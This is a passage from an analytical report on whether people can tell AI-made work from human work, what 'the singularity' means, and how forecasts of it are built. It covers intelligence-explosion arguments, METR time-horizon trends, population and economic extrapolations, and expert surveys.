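Most readers cannot tell from a text whether its label as human or AI work is correct. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. In another study it reviews, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. People who use language models for writing every day do much better, at least with non-fiction. Il Foglio reports that in the second part of *Bot or not*, about 900 people judged who had written a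 story and were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other. People familiar with AI did better, while those who claimed a literary background did worse.

Software can identify AI writing better than most readers can. *StoryScope* compared more than 10,000 human stories with five AI versions of each and could tell them apart by narrative choices alone, after differences in surface style were removed. But in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a detector that caught nearly all the excerpts from prompted models missed nearly all those from fine-tuned models, so a seller could hide AI authorship by fine-tuning a model.

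When labels are false, people still prefer work they believe is human, so AI work labelled as human benefits from that preference. In *Bot or not*, participants gave the highest ratings to AI stories that the researchers had presented as human, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

When a work has no label, people form their own beliefs about who made it. Chen and colleagues found that respondents to the picture test judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference held for all 50 pictures. People may enjoy a picture more once they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. An experiment with poems offers some support for the second explanation. Participants rated each poem before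 guessing its author, and every extra point on a seven-point scale made them 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a person had written it.

Among respondents hostile to AI art, as among those with other opinions of it, between a third and two fifths chose an AI-made work as their favourite and believed that a person had made it. People can therefore keep preferring human work while human artists stop benefiting from that preference, unless buyers have trustworthy evidence of who made each work.

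### What better AI would change

Better AI can remove the lead human work has in quality, and with short fiction it may already have done so for most readers. Where people value a work because a human made it, human work keeps its lead. A more capable model could write a better poem about grief, but it would still not have lost a husband. Premise 4, that a singularity will raise AI work to the human level or beyond in every kind of work, therefore fails for any work judged partly by whether a human made it.

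How much the preference for human work protects it depends on whether readers treat human origin as a bonus or a requirement. In *Bot or not*, the AI stories had a 6% advantage in quality, while a human label was worth about 3%. If the two effects add up, an honestly labelled AI story would still beat an honestly labelled human one by about 3%. A good enough AI piece can outweigh a bonus of that size. But human origin is a requirement for a condolence letter, which is supposed to come from the friend who signs it, so better prose from a model cannot make up for the friend's absence.

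Tastes may also change. De Rooij, who PsyPost says wrote the meta-analysis on visual art, compares today's reactions to the nineteenth-century anxiety about photography, which is now an established art form. The bias in the studies analysed varied with age, which may mean that a generational shift is under way. In a 2023 experiment, only people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human felt less awe at a painting with an AI label (PsyPost, 2023), so the bias might fade if that belief becomes less common.

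None of this evidence comes from following the same people over time, and young people may come to share older people's tastes as they age. The preference could also grow stronger. Abel and Johnson point out that handmade goods still sell for more than machine-made ones that work just as well, and that the Arts and Crafts movement arose partly in response to mass production. The experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans ended in June 2024, before most people had much experience of AI fiction.

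If the preference for human work fades, it will be because people have changed, which could happen long before a singularity or not at all. A forecast of when AI will become far more capable therefore does not predict when readers will stop caring who wrote a poem.

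## What "the singularity" means and what its dates refer to

According to premise 3, a singularity will come by some date. We can test that only if we know which event the date refers to, and people use "singularity" for several different events. Even one person's usage can shift. Sam Altman said in July 2026 that we were "in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026), but in December he said we were "on the eve" of it (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, 2026).

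In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how technological progress seemed to be approaching a similar point in human history, after which human life as we know it could not continue.

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings that the word has picked up since. The three main groups are accelerating change, a limit on prediction, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the human level. A rarer meaning is infinite progress, which few people, if any, find plausible. Another is the moment when growth starts to slow down, which would make a singularity the beginning of calmer times. Sandberg adds that a singularity might be fast or slow, and might be global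 or affect only one group or system.

### An intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described the first version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

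For the singularity in Good's sense to have arrived, AI systems would have to be designing their own successors, with each generation clearly better than the last. In August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). In December Altman still described full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input, as a button nobody had pushed yet (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). So even Altman does not seem to think the singularity has arrived in this sense.

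Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that surpasses people at everything intellectual, but the loop of machines designing better machines only requires skill at designing AI. The loop could therefore start while AI was still poor at other things, such as comedy.

### A limit on prediction

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence and that progress would then become so fast that "our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers had already found that their most careful extrapolations soon led to things they could not imagine.

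Vinge's singularity requires a superhuman mind of some kind, but not necessarily an AI acting alone. He named four possible routes: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Without a superhuman mind, he expected only more new technology than society could ever properly absorb.

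It would be easier to tell whether a superhuman mind exists than whether the future has become unpredictable. People have always failed to predict some things, and a superhuman mind would leave others predictable, just as a chess beginner who cannot guess a grandmaster's next move can still predict who will win. One possible test is whether good forecasters do much worse than they used to on questions about the next year or two. A major war could also have that effect, so even a clear decline would not show that a superhuman mind was the cause.

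### A merger of people and machines

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would merge around 2045. He restated the forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, he still held this view in September 2026 and expected the merger to multiply our intelligence by up to a million. In a 2005 review, which he republished in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin described Kurzweil's singularity as an almost instantaneous change in what it means to be human. Sandberg classifies Kurzweil's view under accelerating change, the process Kurzweil expects to lead to the singularity.

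This singularity will have happened when people do much of their thinking with machinery connected to their brains. That could happen gradually as implants improve, without any intelligence explosion. AI could also far surpass us while surgeons still could not connect it to a brain.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), objects that someone who changes too much may no longer be the same person. If she is right, in some apparent mergers of people with machines, the person would die and a machine would take their place.

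A merger would also complicate the argument about a human lead in quality. AI would then be compared with people who are partly AI and whose work would improve whenever AI did, so it would make little sense to ask whether AI had overtaken them.

### Growth that becomes infinite

The strictest meaning comes closest to the mathematical one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and that AI takes over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total is

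2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so speed would become infinite four years after AI took over. Ordinary exponential growth never does this. A quantity that doubles every two years is finite at every date, however large it gets.

This singularity is unlikely to happen. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule out unlimited speed, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Researchers who use such equations think the equations could describe growth well for a while and then fail. The date on which the quantity becomes infinite is therefore a date by which the equation must have stopped working. In a 1960 model, for example, world population becomes infinite by 2026 (Thorstad, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2024).

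### A time of very fast change

People now often use "the singularity" in a looser sense. The Fortune cover story *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes a turning point at which AI drives change too fast for people to keep up. This requires neither a superhuman mind nor AI that improves itself, and nobody has said how fast the change must be.

Without a threshold, almost any striking event can count as the singularity. In February 2026, Elon Musk called a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity, Ma reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (2026). The psychologist Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the company leaders who use the word has defined it, as far as he knows.

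The feeling that change has just become overwhelming is also poor evidence of a singularity. The neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. Anyone relying on that impression would have seen a turning point in any year. Seth says a singularity would have to "be good at everything and change everything", and he thinks we could recognise one only in hindsight.

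### Two test cases

A singularity could happen in one of these senses but not in another. AI might do every kind of work, including physical work, better than the best people, but improve only slowly. Or AI systems might rapidly improve their own software until they far surpass us at all intellectual work, while most physical work goes on as before.

| Meaning | Better at everything, improving slowly | Software explosion, physical work unchanged |
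|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | No | Yes |
| Vinge's greater-than-human intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Vinge's limit on prediction | Probably not | For science and software, but much less for physical work |
| Kurzweil's merger | No | No |
| Infinite growth | No | No |
| Very fast change | Only if people adopt AI quickly | In some industries |

*Whether a singularity has happened in each future*

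Sandberg calls something like the first future a "linear takeover". In his simple model, human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year until it passes ours. He notes that this could still surprise people, because we notice differences near our own level much more than differences far below it. Steady progress would look like a sudden jump as AI passed through the narrow human range.

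In this first future, people would lose their lead in the quality of work without an intelligence explosion. In the second, Good's singularity would have happened, but a good plumber would still do better work than any machine. Axios likewise warns that even if an intelligence explosion happened quickly inside the AI companies, it could take far longer to transform daily life. A predicted date for an intelligence explosion is therefore not a prediction of when people will lose their lead.

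### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

David Chalmers, a philosopher, turned Good's idea into an argument with explicit premises. He distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly shortened form, the argument is:

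1. Absent defeaters, we will have AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.

Therefore, absent defeaters, we will have superintelligence before too long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters, lack of desire and active prevention. He does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

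One of Chalmers's arguments for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that the emulation would be an AI. Some philosophers object that the brain does things no ordinary computer program could do. Chalmers replies that the argument does not require an ordinary computer, because engineers could build a device that uses whatever processes the brain uses. Others object that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone in this argument, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The emulation argument matters less today, because language models have become much more capable without copying a brain.

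The second premise covers the distance from an average person to the best. Chalmers finds it natural to expect this step soon after the first, because computer technology keeps advancing. But the levels assume that we can place a system on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers makes this assumption for simplicity and admits it is open to question. Current AI makes it harder to accept, because the same generation of models has solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians and has failed to produce an evaluation that METR's researchers would use. It is unclear whether such a system counts as AI, AI+ or neither. A listener who described one of Chalmers's talks for IEET, a technology ethics institute, complained that he would not define the three levels. The published paper defines them, but its definitions don't resolve this difficulty with uneven systems.

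The third premise is the intelligence explosion, which rests on Good's reasoning that if AI+ is better than people at designing machines, it should be able to design something better than itself, which could then do the same. But a series of improvements can go on forever without adding up to much. Suppose the first AI+ has an intelligence of 100 on some scale, the next generation gains 10 points, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, yet none reaches 120. The premise therefore also requires the gains to stay large for long enough. Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the singularity hypothesis, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and focuses his criticism on this kind of sustained growth.

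The argument gives no date by itself. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so superintelligence in 2200 would fit his conclusion. Separately, in 2010, he estimated that human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. Anyone who wants a nearer date has to estimate when the first premise will come true and how quickly the developments in the other two will follow.

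A forecaster also has to estimate how likely the defeaters are. Altman said in the same December interview that AI companies would need common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. If they agreed on strict limits and kept to them, that would be active prevention in Chalmers's sense. Superintelligence could then come much later than the technology alone would allow, even if all three premises are true.

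### What each date refers to

Most of the older forecasts name a definite event. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky's 1996 article predicted a singularity by 2021, but Chalmers notes that the article is now marked "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the estimate.

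Company leaders have been less precise. Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that we were "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took Altman to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

At Davos in January 2026, Musk gave a date for a clearer event, saying that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than 2027 (The Star, *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here*, 2026). In July, according to Axios, he wrote that AI was already superhuman at many things and that we were in the singularity.

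Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ended a Google event in May by saying that we were at the "foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that the wording was deliberate (Albergotti, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, 2026). In a conversation published in June (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), he said that in ten years we would probably realise we had been standing in those foothills. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential".

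| Who and when | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | By 2000 | An ultraintelligent machine |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 (later abandoned) | By 2021 | A singularity |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and since | About 2029 | Human-level AI |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and since | About 2045 | Merger of people and machines |
| Altman, June 2025 | Already under way | A "takeoff" |
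| Musk, January 2026 | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | AI smarter than any human |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | None; "foothills" now | Not defined |
| Altman and Musk, July 2026 | Now | Not defined |
| Altman, December 2026 | Very soon | Not defined; he describes AI making discoveries at an "incredible rate" |

Kurzweil's 2045 and Altman's "now", 19 years apart, are dates for different events. They could both be right, Altman that AI is already changing the world too fast to follow and Kurzweil that people will merge with machines in 2045. Musk's two statements also fit together only if he means different things by them. In January he expected AI smarter than any human within two years, and by July he said that the singularity was here because AI was superhuman at "many things". Vinge, by contrast, used "the singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

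Altman may not have changed his mind either when he went from "in" the singularity to "on the eve" of it. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* describes a "soft takeoff" that takes years and whose exact beginning and end are debatable. If we are in one, both descriptions could be defensible, but we could learn little from either about when anything will happen.

Other forecasts do conflict. Musk expects AI smarter than any human by 2027, before Kurzweil expects it even to reach the human level, around 2029. Marcus thinks superintelligence probably won't come this decade, which also conflicts with Vinge's deadline of 2030. These forecasts concern similar enough events that later evidence could show who was wrong, if the forecasters agree on what AI must be able to do.

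Marcus set out a standard in a bet with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, which involves ten tasks on which AI would have to match the best people. According to Live Science, they include writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting legal briefs without invented cases and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus judged that AI could do at most two of them. He was writing soon after Altman's July remark, before AI's mathematical results of October and November, so his count may be out of date.

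Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. That is fair when people don't define the word, but less fair to Vinge's forecast or Musk's from January, because both men named an event and a deadline, so their forecasts can turn out to be wrong.

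## Dates taken from trends and from expert surveys

Most dates for a singularity come from extending a trend until it reaches a threshold or from asking experts when they expect it. Some newer forecasts start instead from AI speeding up its own research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year.

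Anyone who predicts a date by extending a trend assumes that the trend will continue, that the quantity measured tracks the ability in question, and that reaching a chosen threshold means the predicted event has happened. Four well-known extrapolations show how each assumption can be wrong.

### World population

The 1960 model in which world population becomes infinite in 2026 was the work of the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year. They supposed instead that people who can communicate get better at coping with nature as their numbers rise, so that the percentage itself goes up. That leads to the equation

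N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where N is the population in year t and the other letters are constants. The best value for k was 0.99, which means that the population roughly doubles every time the years left until t₀ fall by half. At t₀ it is infinite. The best value for t₀ was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026.

The exact day was not meant to be taken seriously. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

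The equation fitted two thousand years of history with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Napoleon, with the data of his own time, could have predicted the date to within 30 years. The equation stayed close to the real population for another three decades. It gives 5.6 billion people for the start of 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, notes that the real population was then still ahead of the equation's schedule. After that, the equation soon gave figures that were far too high. It gives 27 billion people for the start of 2020 and 96 billion for the start of 2025, when there were a little over 8 billion.

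Cohen's explanation is that people chose to have fewer children, which the model did not allow for. The growth could not have continued in any case. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* points out that even in ideal conditions a population can at most double every generation, but in the equation the last doublings take months and then days.

Von Foerster probably expected the trend to end. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that he did not believe in the date and thought social, biological or ecological limits would hold the population down. The 1960 paper recommended cutting the average family to a little over two children, which is close to today's world average. The trend ended because its cause changed, and past data on population size could not have shown that this was coming.

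### Computing power and the brain

Ray Kurzweil based his dates on the trend in how much computing $1,000 can buy. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that imitating what a human brain does takes about 10^16 calculations per second, and projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2020. He allowed most of another decade for the software, and so predicted human-level AI for 2029.

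For 2045 he used a much higher threshold. On his curve, $1,000 would then buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as ten billion brains. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, one year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all the people alive. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he thought a change of that size would be profound. The calculation doesn't address the merger he expects that year. Someone who thought a factor of a million was profound enough could have used the same curve to pick a date seven or eight years earlier.

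Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, but with a fast exponential trend even a poor estimate gives a fairly narrow range of dates. In a 2020 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith treated anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second as plausible, a range of 10,000 to 1. Kurzweil's curve rises tenfold every two and a half years, so changing the estimate by a factor of 10,000 moves the date by only ten years.

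The link between computing power per dollar and AI's ability has turned out to be the weaker part of Kurzweil's argument. In 2023 the best graphics cards delivered well under a tenth of the 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 that his schedule called for. AI improved greatly anyway, because companies spent billions of dollars on chips and found better ways to train models. Human-level AI could still arrive by 2029, but that would not vindicate his curve, because AI's ability depends on more than computing power per dollar.

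### World output

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), also for Open Philanthropy, applies an equation like von Foerster's to world economic output since 10,000 BCE. Growth was extremely slow for most of that time and is now about 3% a year, so over the long run the growth rate has risen along with output. Roodman added random shocks, so each run of his model takes a different path. When the model is fitted to the data, output is almost certain to explode to infinity, and in half of the runs it does so by 2047.

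The random shocks in Roodman's model let him check how surprising each observation would have been to someone who had only the earlier data. Most fell near the middle of the predicted range, a better record than most theories of economic history have. He took the good fit as a sign that the human economy is unstable more than that it is bound to rise, and he did not conclude that output will become infinite. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the predicted explosion became a collapse.

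His date also conflicts with the last two centuries, during which income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas about how to produce things. One likely reason growth stopped accelerating is that richer people now have fewer children, which is also why von Foerster's prediction failed. If AI could do the work of researchers, extra output might again lead to extra ideas, but the evidence for that has to come from AI rather than from medieval economic history.

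A median date also doesn't show how late the singularity could come. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a related model in which improvements to AI arrive at random, but faster as AI gets better. If the strength of this feedback is uncertain and might be barely enough for an explosion, the average waiting time is infinite, even if an explosion is certain to come eventually. A median date still exists, but very late dates remain possible. When the strength of the feedback is known exactly, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. A forecaster who is unsure by three years with nine years to go will still be unsure by one year with three to go.

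In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what should already be changing if computers were about to make growth explode. Productivity growth should be speeding up, for example, and a rising share of income should be going to the owners of capital instead of to workers. Five of his seven tests were negative. The other two measures, capital's share of income and the share of capital that consists of information technology, were moving in the predicted direction, but at recent rates they would take about a century to reach the levels a singularity requires.

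Nordhaus's data end before the present AI boom, so the results may be different now. His method still has an advantage over Roodman's because it tests the supposed cause of the explosion and not just the shape of a curve. The predicted date also depends heavily on which period a forecaster extends. Extending Roodman's twelve thousand years of data gives a date in the middle of this century, while extending Nordhaus's few recent decades gives a date in the next century at the earliest.

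### How METR measures a time horizon

Many current forecasts are based on the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete with a given probability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose to measure length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* both describe METR's five-step procedure.

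1. METR assembles tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version in use until late 2026 had 228.
2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR averages the times of the successful ones, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks there were no usable times, so an expert's value took their place.
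3. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time, t: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. A higher α means a more capable AI, and β controls how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β.

The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. If β were 0.7, for example, an AI with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

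The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

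METR plots each model's horizon against its release date to get a trend. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use the release dates when it fits the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data, not from the method.

### From a time horizon to a date

The horizon's growth has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the historical rate.

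If doubling times kept shrinking in this way, they could add up to a finite total, as in Yudkowsky's example, and the horizon would then become infinite at a definite date. A few switches to faster exponential growth would also shorten the doubling times, but the horizon would stay finite. METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, the kind of curve von Foerster used. Epoch AI's fit of two straight lines likewise suggests a single change of pace, when reasoning models arrived.

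With an exponential curve, the forecaster has to supply the threshold. The following dates start from a horizon of 16 hours:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human work (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 37 months | 72 months |

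*Time for the 50% horizon to grow from 16 hours to each threshold*

If the fast trend holds, raising the threshold from one year of work to ten delays the date by only a year. The date depends more on the assumed doubling time than on the threshold. None of these thresholds is a singularity in any of the usual senses. Forecasters would still have to argue that an AI that completes half of all year-long software tasks could design its own successors or do other kinds of work.

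### Trouble at long task lengths

METR's measurements became less reliable as time horizons grew longer. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The problem had already appeared in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 got a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate. Only 19 software tasks in the set were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least once, so few were left that could show how much further its ability went.

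The November update added much longer tasks, but long tasks are expensive to time, so their lengths are more often guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published that month, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the uncertainty in the human times was handled. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

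The doubling time matters more to a forecast than the horizon's length. At 3.6 months per doubling, changing the length by a factor of 2.3 moves the date by only about four months. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they did.

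Even if tasks were timed perfectly, some doublings of the time horizon might be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data, rather than assuming, how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes people. Difficulty hardly rose with length for tasks of between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks in the data, and anyone who extends the trend assumes that the curve stays straight.

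Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the objection more general. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but no measure of AI capability has units like that. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" can therefore depend on what someone chose to plot. If the time horizon doubles every few months, growth is exponential when measured in hours and linear when measured in doublings, and neither description is the true one. The trend can still support testable forecasts, such as that AI will complete a certain class of 100-hour tasks by a certain month, but the objection weakens forecasts that infer an explosion in ability from the steepness of the curve.

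Longer tasks may also be easier to divide. Cotra notes that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one small error, but a month-long project splits into parts fairly well, and projects that take years of work nearly always do. If so, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers need no view of the whole might itself take two months. But if it works even partly, AI with a time horizon of a few weeks could make progress on much longer projects.

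### Benchmark hours and working hours

METR says its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They come with full instructions, and the people who set the human times were new to the work, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work. The link between a task's length and its difficulty can also disappear, as it did in the Remote Labor Index's July results.

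OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison between real work and the benchmark. Udinmwen reported that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on its own research. Months earlier, METR could no longer reliably measure the best models because their horizons on its benchmark were above 16 hours. If the two horizons grew equally fast, going from three hours to 16 would take less than nine months, so real work would be only a little behind the benchmark.

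The growing gap that Naam reports, based on OpenAI's figures for June to October 2026, would contradict this. Those figures cover only four months at one company, and the kinds of tasks that staff hand over may have changed. Still, a growing gap would be worse for the forecasts than a large but constant one, because it would make later dates increasingly wrong instead of delaying every date by the same amount.

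### Asking the experts

In the largest survey of AI researchers, the forecast date depended heavily on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, released in January 2024 by the research group AI Impacts, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2116.

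The two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Differences between the two groups of respondents cannot explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. Slow adoption by employers cannot explain it either, because both questions concerned only what machines could do.

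The wording probably led people to imagine different things. "Every task" prompts a judgement about AI in general, and someone who has watched AI improve may picture a very capable machine. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and one that the respondent expected to be among the last to be automated, so respondents already had a concrete obstacle in mind. "Occupation" may also make respondents think of parts of a job that no list of tasks includes, such as taking responsibility for a patient.

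The form of the question had a smaller effect. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a given number of years. The second form tended to produce later dates.

Anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date for the end of human advantages should also quote 2116, the date from the question about occupations, since that question describes the event at least as closely. A year earlier, the answers to the same two questions were 2060 and 2164. Moving the earlier date by thirteen years is a large change in one year, though ChatGPT had come out in between and the researchers had good reason to reconsider.

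For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. This result doesn't give a date for AGI, and developers have changed their methods since.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has 339 members from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research. They answer new questions regularly, so a change in the average means that people have changed their minds, not that different people replied. In the first results, the panel considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, and gave the fastest a 23% chance and the slowest 28%. In the fastest, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and shortens years of research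 to days or weeks. A scenario this specific is easier to check than "human-level AI". The forecasts show that many experts did not share the confidence of the company leaders who were already announcing a singularity.

### The record of past predictions

Experts have been predicting human-level AI since the field began. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) and found that over a third put the event 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date in that range is soon enough to excite people, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 24 years away when he published it, and so was the AI Impacts date of 2047 when the researchers answered in 2023.

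This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the dates are worthless. People who expect AI in 200 years rarely publish a prediction, so published dates will cluster in the near future even if opinion as a whole does not. Also, if people keep predicting AI in 20 years, one of those predictions will eventually be right.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed that this conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala had taken one column to show whether the predictor was an expert, but it recorded how the prediction was made, for instance by appeal to expert authority. They agreed with her correction. Their data therefore do not show whether experts know more about the date than non-experts do.

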